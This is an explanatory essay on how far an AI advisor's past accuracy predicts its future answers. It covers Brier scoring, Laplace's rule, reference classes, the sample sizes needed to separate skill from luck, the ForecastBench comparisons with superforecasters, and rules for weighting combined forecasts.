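# How much to trust an AI advisor's track record when versions, conditions and questions change

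## What does an advisor's past accuracy say about its next answer?

An advisor's track record is the set of its past answers together with what turned out to be true. Advice here means any answer that someone else may act on, such as a probability, a recommendation, or a yes or no. People have long used track records to choose among doctors, stockbrokers and weather forecasters, and they now use them for AI systems that give advice on diagnoses, contracts and investments. If an advisor was right nine times in ten, that is evidence that it will be right again. The strength of that evidence depends on what went into the record and on how closely the next question resembles the old ones.

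### Scoring answers and measuring reliance

An advisor's record can only include resolved questions, because people can't mark an answer until they know the outcome. They will know by the end of March whether the central bank cut rates that month, but they may need thirty years to learn whether a retirement plan was sound, and they may never get a clear answer.

Yes-or-no answers can be scored by counting how many were right. Many advisors state probabilities instead, and the most common measure for those is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. Here is a record of four forecasts.

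| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Monday | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rain on Tuesday | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Rain on Wednesday | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Rain on Thursday | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.50, so the Brier score is 0.125. Saying 50% every day would have scored 0.25. The skill score is the percentage by which an advisor's error is smaller than a simple baseline's error on the same cases. Here, it is 50%.

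The score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a mark that gave forecasters no reason for "playing the system", that is, for announcing something other than what they believed. His score does this. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, and a worse one, 0.30, by saying that it will certainly stay dry. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so older papers report figures twice as large.)

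Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This is fairly easy to achieve. Someone who every morning gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain that day is well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. Brier made much the same point when he noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1, provided the outcomes bear them out.

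Trusting an advisor is different from relying on it, which means acting on its advice. A person can say they trust an advisor and ignore it, or distrust it and follow it because they have nothing better. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) separates a layperson's trust in an expert into judgments of expertise, integrity and benevolence. A record of right answers is mostly evidence of expertise.

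Psychologists measure reliance with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used the standard set-up: participants answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and answered again. The formula is

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

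Someone who starts at 40%, reads advice of 80% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The advisor's record is one of the few things that could settle whether that weight was sensible.

### Why a layperson turns to the record

The alternative is to judge the reasoning behind the advice, which a layperson often can't do. In *Experts*, the standard philosophical treatment of this problem, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could have good grounds for believing one expert over a rival. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

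The premises of an expert's arguments usually come from the field that the novice does not know, so the novice can judge only how the expert argues. Goldman allowed that an expert who meets every objection, while her rival meets none, shows some sign of superior knowledge. He put much less weight on quick and smooth replies, because coaching can produce those. AI systems make this problem worse because they produce fluent text easily. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displaying a model's written-out reasoning steps encourages people to credit it with superior knowledge and defer to it.

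Goldman showed with Bayes' rule that once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever his guru believes would agree either way, so his agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. Nor does the agreement of a thousand such disciples. Ten copies of one AI model giving the same answer is close to this case.

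Evidence of bias is easier to get than evidence of past accuracy. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap gives a novice reason to discount a source, but it doesn't show what the right answer is.

The remaining evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best. He argued that novices can judge a track record even in a field they don't understand, because a statement they can't check at one time may be easy to check at another. Almost nobody in 2000 could say whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A novice who sees an astronomer get such predictions right again and again can infer, without learning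 any astronomy, that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, because lucky guessing is a poor explanation when thousands of wrong answers were possible. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repairs work.

Goldman acknowledged that novices only occasionally have the records they need to judge an expert's past accuracy. A juror, for example, cannot collect the past results of the expert witnesses in a trial. An AI advisor's accuracy is easier to examine, because anyone with access can ask it hundreds of questions and mark the answers.

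### From 45 right answers out of 50 to the next one

Suppose that someone has done so, and that the advisor got 45 of 50 yes-or-no questions right. Call its long-run accuracy on such questions *p*. Before seeing any answers, the user treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each right answer multiplies the plausibility of a given *p* by *p*, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1 − *p*. After the 50 answers the plausibility of *p* is proportional to *p*⁴⁵(1 − *p*)⁵. The average of that distribution is

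(45 + 1) / (50 + 2) = 46/52, or about 88%.

This is Laplace's rule of succession: add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, then take the proportion. The result sits a little below the raw 90% because the prior pulls it toward one half. (A user with reason to expect a good advisor, or a bad one, would start from a different prior.)

The distribution also puts *p* between about 79% and 96% with 95% probability. There is roughly a 4% chance that the advisor's true accuracy is below 80%, and a 40% chance that it is above 90%. Only the 88% matters for a single yes-or-no decision about the next answer, but the width of the range also matters to someone about to hand over a thousand decisions. The range narrows as more answers are marked.

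### Which questions count as alike?

The 88% estimate treats all 50 questions as the same kind. Suppose 30 were about science, with 29 answered correctly, and 20 were about law, with 16 answered correctly. Six of the legal questions concerned statutes passed this year, and the advisor got three of those right. If the user now asks about a new statute, Laplace's rule gives 88% based on the full record, 77% based on the legal questions and 50% based on the questions about new statutes. All three estimates are calculated correctly from the same advisor's answers, and they differ only because they count different sets of questions.

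A case belongs to many classes, and the probability we assign to it depends on which class we pick. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argued that versions of it affect the other main interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation.

Using the narrowest class that fits does not work, because a class of cases identical in every respect to the present one is empty, as Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They repeat an example in which only 10 of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. Ten of the spectators were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian, and there are no data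 on other Canadian scouts.

So a narrower class makes the record more relevant but leaves less evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of human-computer question answering, recommends showing users the AI's results by topic, for example that it helped on 8 of 10 science questions. That is surely more relevant to a science question than one overall percentage. But if 8 of 10 is a count of right answers, the method used above for 45 of 50 gives a range of 48% to 94%, so the advisor could still be no more accurate than a coin flip.

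Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution for people who make many predictions. Two models of when the advisor is right may both fit its record so far but often disagree. People can then check the advisor's results on the questions where the models disagree. Because the models predict different success rates on those questions, the results will count against at least one of them, and its owner can correct it. A hospital that marks thousands of AI answers can repeat this until no large disagreement remains. A person with one question about a new statute has no such results to check and must decide on other grounds, such as knowing that the advisor's training ended before the statute passed.

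### What the 88% takes for granted

One of the four assumptions behind the figure is that the new question is similar to the old ones. That assumption fails in the statute example, and it fails less noticeably when an advisor's record comes from textbook cases and its users bring it messy ones.

Using the figure also assumes that the same advisor is still answering. If the company behind an AI product switches to a new model after question 50, the product's name stays the same, but the 45 right answers came from the old model.

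The record also has to be complete. Suppose the vendor published 50 marked answers, 45 of them right, and left out 20 more, of which only 8 were right. The full record is 53 out of 70, or 76%, and nobody could work that out from the published answers. Omissions can also be accidental. A user who keeps a mental tally will remember the striking successes and forget the questions that were never settled.

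Finally, past accuracy is a good guide to the next answer only if the advisor behaves the same way whether or not it is being scored. If an employer checks every tenth report and the analyst knows which ones, the analyst can take care over those and rush the rest. The checked reports would then overstate the quality of most of the analyst's work, even if each was scored correctly.

A record of 45 correct answers out of 50 gives an estimate of 46/52 whether or not the assumptions hold, so the user has to check the assumptions separately.

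### Accuracy and usefulness

Even when all four assumptions hold, the 88% is an estimate of how often the advisor will be right, but a user wants to know how much the advice will help them. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much people benefit from using it to make decisions.

An advisor's overall accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy when it gives a particular answer. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), 96.6% of them were correct. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's "tornado" forecasts were correct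 in only 28 of 100 cases, compared with 2,680 of 2,703 for "no tornado".

Finley's forecasts were still useful. He gave warning on 28 of the 51 occasions with tornadoes. Always forecasting "no" has a higher percentage correct but gives no warnings, so it is less useful to a farmer deciding whether to go down to the cellar.

An advisor's usefulness also depends on what the user already knows. Suppose an advisor answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the user, working alone, would get the same 95 right and the same five wrong. Their answers are identical, so following the advisor changes nothing, despite its excellent record.

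Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of an AI's advice as how much the best use of it would reduce expected loss, compared with the best use of what the person already knows. In their model, the person and the AI draw on a common pool of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Suppose the AI is exactly as accurate as the person, whose expected squared error alone is 0.20 (in the model's terms, a prior of precision 1 and evidence of precision 4 on each side). With the AI's accuracy held fixed, their formula puts the error with well-used advice at 0.11 if there is no overlap, 0.16 if the overlap is one half, and 0.19 if it is nine tenths.

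Conversely, an advisor that is of little use alone can be valuable when combined with another. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. Taken alone, an alarm from either means the patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If their errors are independent, alarms from both raise the chance to 83.1%. If the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, the second alarm leaves the chance at 6.5%.

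A doctor who mistakes the X-ray case for the independent one will be far too confident. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and show that it can leave a person worse off with the advice than without it. In the numerical case above, when the evidence overlaps completely, a person who counts it twice increases their error from 0.20 to 0.21 while believing that it has fallen to 0.11.

An ordinary accuracy figure doesn't show whether the advisor errs on the same questions as the user, so the user would need a record of where each one errs. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that if the AI tends to err where the person does not, the person can combine the two sources in a way that guarantees an improvement, even when unsure how good each one is.

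People may also fail to use the information an advisor adds. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the information relevant to a decision different sets of answers contained. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of it, and the decisions of unaided people contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions contained about 30%.

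## How many checked answers does it take to tell skill from luck?

Getting 45 out of 50 answers right suggests that an advisor's accuracy is between 79% and 96%, a range that could include both a good advisor and a mediocre one. Suppose one advisor gets 85% of yes-or-no questions right over the long run and another gets 80%, making 50 more mistakes per thousand decisions. If a user checks 50 answers from each, the worse advisor will score higher about one time in five.

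### Telling 85% from 80%

Luck has less effect on a score as the answers add up. If an advisor's true accuracy is *p*, the share that it gets right out of *n* questions has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When the two advisors answer separate sets of questions, the variances add, so the gap between their scores has a standard error of

√[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / *n*] = √(0.2875 / *n*).

By the usual convention, a 5% two-sided test, researchers accept a gap as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good advisors would show such a gap 5% of the time. Researchers also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist, which they call 80% power. For that, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting the five-point gap equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

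*n* = 2.80² × 0.2875 / 0.05² ≈ 900

answers from each advisor, so 1,800 altogether. The gap enters this formula squared, so small differences in accuracy get expensive very quickly. The table shows the cost for a user who can mark 50 answers a month from each advisor.

| True accuracies | Answers needed from each | Time at 50 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 4 months |
| 85% and 80% | 900 | 18 months |
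| 82.5% and 80% | 3,800 | over 6 years |
| 81% and 80% | 24,600 | 41 years |

Giving both advisors the same questions usually makes the number needed much smaller. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better, so the comparison depends only on the questions that exactly one gets right. Suppose the better advisor alone is right on 10% of the questions and the worse one alone on 5%. The variance per question then falls from 0.2875 to 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the same calculation gives about 460 shared questions. If those rates are 7% and 2%, about 275 are enough.

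This method needs fewer questions when the advisors make similar mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 29% of the questions and the user will still need 900 questions, although the same 900 can test both advisors. Two versions of the same model probably agree on most questions, so the method suits them well.

Correlated outcomes raise the required number of answers again. Ten questions about whether ten European stock indices will fall in March are close to one question, because one bad week could settle most of them. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of questions in each related group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The 900 answers needed become about 2,500, which would take more than four years at 50 a month.

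### Eighteen months of marking and ten weeks between versions

AI companies replace their models much faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed twelve weeks later, on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that, on 9 November. A user checking 50 answers a month would have checked about 140 from Fable 5 by the time Fable 5.1 came out. Even with 140 checked answers from each of two versions, the user could reliably tell them apart only if the gap in accuracy was about as wide as 85% versus 71%.

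Customers can stay on an old version until it is retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest retirement dates for the three models as 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2027, a year after each release. Someone who started marking answers on release day could therefore count on about 600, only two thirds of the 900.

The calculation also assumes that outcomes arrive promptly. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, calls live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". A developer who changes a prompt has to wait months to learn whether the change helped, and by then the news, the mix of questions and the rival systems have also changed. Testing on past questions whose outcomes are already known is faster, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can leak into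 such tests.

Someone who just has to pick one of two equally priced advisors should choose the one with the higher score, or toss a coin if they tie. After 50 answers from each, this will pick the better advisor about three times in four. They need 900 answers only if they want to claim that one advisor is better, or would have to pay a lot to switch.

### Picking the best of many

Users often choose among dozens of advisors, and each extra one raises the chance that at least one scores well by luck. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) works out how many events it takes to pick a near-best forecaster from *n* forecasters.

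Accuracy here means 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's probabilities and the events' true probabilities. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, but the Brier score is a good stand-in for accuracy. On a shared set of questions, a forecaster's expected Brier score is 1 minus their accuracy, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. A forecaster whose accuracy is 0.02 higher than another's therefore has an expected Brier score 0.02 lower.

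Suppose the organisers pick whoever has the best total score after *m* events, and will accept anyone whose accuracy is within *ε* of the best. They can make a bad pick only if the best forecaster's average score comes out more than *ε*/2 worse than expected, or if some unacceptable forecaster's comes out more than *ε*/2 better than expected. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results can stray, puts the chance of this for any one forecaster below *e*^(−*mε*²/2). For the whole field, the chance is at most *n* times that. If the organisers accept a probability *δ* of a bad pick, they need

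*m* = 2 ln(*n*/*δ*) / *ε*²

events. With 100 forecasters, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk of a bad pick, that is about 1,520 events. A field of 10,000 needs only about 2,440, because the number of forecasters appears inside a logarithm. Tightening the tolerance costs far more. Picking someone within 0.02 of the best out of 100 takes about 38,000 events.

Frongillo and colleagues also proved that no selection method can guarantee success with fewer than some constant times log(*n*)/*ε*² events. In their warm-up case, Alice always says 100% and Bob always says 0%, and the true probability of every event is either slightly above one half (½ + *ε*) or slightly below it (½ − *ε*). Finding the better forecaster then amounts to finding which way a coin is biased. Over *m* flips, the bias moves the expected number of heads by *mε*, while luck typically moves the count by about √*m*/2. The bias can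 be detected reliably only once *mε* is clearly larger than √*m*/2, which takes on the order of 1/*ε*² flips.

These are worst-case figures, and sensible forecasters are easier to compare than Alice and Bob. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. Detecting an average difference of 0.02 then takes about 800 questions by the method used for 85% and 80%, compared with 18,400 by the general formula for two forecasters.

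The formula also assumes that events are independent and that forecasters report what they believe. A prize for first place gives them a reason not to. In another example from the paper, an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is the best forecaster by far, but she can't win, because the outcome will favour either Bob or Charlie. She would have a better chance of winning if she gave an extreme forecast. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, admitted to adjusting his predictions in this way.

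Frongillo and colleagues show that organisers can remove most of this incentive by drawing the winner at random, using odds that rise steeply with total score. Their guarantee for this method has the same log(*n*)/*ε*² form but a much larger constant. It requires about 166,000 events for 100 forecasters, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk.

### A hundred equally skilled entrants

Suppose 100 advisors all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each answers its own set of 200 questions. The top one will typically score about 87%. Its owner may well advertise that number, but its expected score on the next 200 questions is still 80%.

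A significance test doesn't solve this problem if people run it on 100 advisors. Suppose someone uses a one-sided 5% test to check whether each advisor is more than 80% accurate. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average five will pass. This is true whether the advisors come from 100 companies or are all variants from one company that publishes only its best result.

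The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 entrants, each would have to pass at 0.05%, which brings the chance of any false pass back to about 5%. At this stricter threshold, separating 85% from 80% takes about 2,150 answers each instead of 900.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

All of these difficulties come up in ForecastBench, a public contest in which the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for outstanding results in earlier tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described its rules in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are "dataset questions", generated from data such as share prices and inflation rates, and half are "market questions",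 taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so raw scores would favor those who got easier ones. The institute therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. After this adjustment, an entrant that scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.12 does better than one that scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.07. On dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty with a statistical model that separates the effect of the question from the effect of the forecaster.

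A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that a reliable estimate takes about that much data. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) also describes a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. A system joins it after 225 of those questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission.

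The institute says its own stability analysis suggests these early rankings are robust. But in March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, and by mid-April three of them had fallen back below as more questions resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* attributed this to noise in a small sample. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. Luck is a less likely explanation for that many, but they are weaker evidence than 17 independent results, because these systems answer overlapping questions and three of the leading entries came from one company, Torchcast.

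On the main leaderboard, the best AI model in October 2025 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had "likely reached parity". For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, 41% of the time. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

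A high p-value is weak evidence that two advisors are equally accurate. With 100 answers from each, a standard test would miss the difference between 85% and 80% accuracy about 85% of the time, and a report would then describe the advisors as statistically indistinguishable. To show that they are about equally accurate, the institute would have to show that the plausible range for the gap excludes any difference large enough to matter. Picking the top system from a field of hundreds also introduces a selection effect, because that system has probably been a bit lucky.

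The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute reads the results as parity rather than a win for AI. The comparison has also lost the advantage of shared questions. Bastani and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the two could be compared only through older models that had answered both sets.

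A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment would lose business if its clients decided that AI was just as good, which is a reason to discount its conclusions somewhat. But the institute concedes the point about the 2024 baseline. The point about teamwork also has some merit, though the human score is a median over several forecasters and so already includes some of the benefit of pooling.

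Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems are just repeating market prices. Entrants to the main leaderboard receive the current price for each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions. A system that copies a good market will score well, but it adds nothing for a user who can look up the price.

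Dominus tries to test this in *The Copier Line* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis that compares 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. By Dominus's count, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus also counts only 57 resolved market questions behind the superforecasters' score. Someone should recompute these figures from the institute's public files before anyone relies on them.

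The finding that nobody beat the market also depends on how Dominus made the correction. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a cut-off that loosens as more entries pass it. In a test for winners only, a lone winner needs a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, so Cassi's system (0.004) and the superforecasters (0.017) both fail. In a test for differences in either direction, the 442 losers loosen the cut-off to about 0.04. Cassi's system and the superforecasters would then pass, even with their p-values doubled to allow for the second direction.

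A better comparison needs people and current AI systems to answer the same questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. On 19 November, Scott Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gave professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions in summer 2026. The professionals did better, but their lead was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935; Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

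## How should past accuracy be turned into weights?

When the records are too short to show which of several advisors is best, a user can combine their answers instead of picking one. The usual way is a weighted average. If advisor *i* states the probability *p*ᵢ and has the weight *w*ᵢ, the combined forecast is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

with weights that add up to 1. There are many rules for getting the weights from a record. They differ mainly in how strongly the weights respond to past scores, and in whether they allow for advisors who make the same mistakes.

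### Equal weights

The simplest rule ignores the records and gives each of *n* advisors a weight of 1/*n*. Suppose three advisors put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 30%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.23. The average forecast is 57%, and its squared error is only 0.19. An identity guarantees this kind of gain:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

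Here that is 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19. So the average forecast never does worse than the advisors on average, and it gains more when they disagree more. It can easily do worse than the best advisor, who scored 0.04, but to rely on that advisor instead, the user would have had to know beforehand which one was best.

### Minimum-variance weights

In 1969 Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each set to choose the weights. Suppose that both advisors' errors average zero, that their typical sizes (standard deviations) are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, and that their correlation is *ρ*. If the first advisor has weight *w*, the variance of the combined error is

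*w*²*σ*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*₁*σ*₂.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

*w* = (*σ*₂² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂).

If two advisors have error sizes of 1 and 1.2 and their errors are independent, *w* = 1.44/2.44, so the weights are 0.59 and 0.41. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, *w* = 0.48/0.52, and the weights become 0.92 and 0.08. Both advisors are as accurate as before, but the second adds little because it tends to be wrong when the first is wrong, and by a larger amount.

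At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the better advisor a weight of 1.29 and the worse one a weight of −0.29. The worse advisor's answer is then useful mainly for indicating the error the two share, which the negative weight partly cancels.

Correlations this high are common with probability forecasts, because the advisors are forecasting the same outcome. If two advisors both forecast about 70% and the event doesn't happen, both forecasts are too high by about 70 percentage points, even if the advisors used entirely different evidence.

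### Why equal weights are so hard to beat

The user has to estimate *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and *ρ* from the record. Over decades of studies, economists have found that equal weights often do better than weights estimated this way. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, and the main explanation is that the estimates are noisy.

If the weight differs from its best value by *d*, the variance of the combined error rises by *d*²(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂). Equal weights are off by a fixed amount, while estimated weights are off by a random amount that shrinks as the record grows. For normally distributed errors, regression theory implies that estimating the weight from *n* past answers raises the variance by an average of *V*/(*n* − 2), where *V* is the variance under the best weights. The two methods perform equally well on average when the record is long enough for this increase to equal the increase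 from using equal weights.

| Error sizes | Correlation | Best weight for the better advisor | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights | Past answers needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.590 | 0.610 | 32 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 1.090 | 13 |
| 1 and 1.05 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.524 | 0.526 | about 420 |

So estimated weights need few past answers to beat equal weights when the advisors differ a lot or share most of their errors, but very many when the advisors are independent and about equally good. In that last case, equal weights lose almost no accuracy. Estimating weights for *k* advisors from *n* past answers adds *V*(*k* − 1)/(*n* − *k*) to the variance, and this increase grows with the number of advisors. With 50 past answers, it is about 2% for two advisors and over 22% for ten.

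The usual remedy is to shrink the estimated weights towards equality:

final weight = *λ* × estimated weight + (1 − *λ*) × 1/*k*.

For the independent pair with errors of 1 and 1.2, the best *λ* is close to *n*/(*n* + 30), so the user should go about halfway from equal weights to the estimated ones after 30 answers, and about nine tenths of the way after 300. Going halfway after 30 answers adds half as much error as either extreme. The user can't know the right constant, because it depends on the true errors, but after 30 answers almost any compromise does better than both extremes.

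Another remedy, which Bates and Granger considered, is to ignore the correlation and make each weight proportional to 1/*σ*². When the true correlation is 0.8, this gives the better advisor a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.92, for a variance of 1.05. That is better than equal weights (1.09) but worse than using the better advisor alone (1.00).

### Cooke's seed questions

An expert on volcanoes or nuclear accidents may never build up much of a record, because the events are rare. Roger Cooke's classical model, from the 1980s, addresses this with seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each unknown quantity, the expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

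Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe the two scores behind the weights. Statistical accuracy measures whether the percentiles were right. They divide the range of possible answers into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the parts actually contain shares *s*₁ to *s*₄ of *n* true values, the mismatch is

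2*n* × Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*s*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ),

where the *p*ⱼ are the expected shares. The score is the probability that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large for an expert whose percentiles were right. Suppose that, on ten seed questions, one expert's four parts contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values, and another's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. The first expert scores 0.83. The second is badly overconfident, with only four of ten true values inside the 90% ranges, and scores 0.002.

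The other score, informativeness, is higher when the expert concentrates probability on a small part of the plausible values. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Within a panel, statistical accuracy often varies by factors of thousands and informativeness by much less, so in many studies one expert gets all the weight.

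Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when scored on the same seed questions used to set them, which is a weak test. Colson and Cooke therefore computed weights from 80% of the seed questions, scored the combination on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke's weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) used more data and found that Cooke's weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

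The weighted combinations won because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, they were considerably more informative than the equal-weight combinations but had somewhat lower statistical accuracy (0.43 against 0.54). The comparison also used the same product of scores that the method uses to set its weights, and Cooke invented the method.

Earlier tests had mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen tested Cooke's weights by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the others. The weights came out ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant one across 40.

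Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against his weights. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the observed results, the two get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Remove one tail, and the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The missing result gets the same 32% whichever toss is removed. The objection is fair, but the example also shows that the weights are unstable, since removing one toss in ten moved them from 50:50 to 80:20.

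Real expert panels have the same problem. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues computed the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the total weight to all of it, depending on the set.

The differences between experts are mostly real. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, a panel's average statistical accuracy should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of panels.

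Cooke's weights helped most when a panel included an expert with high statistical accuracy. On held-out questions, the weighted combination scored 2.1 times as high as the equal-weight one when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high on the other panels.

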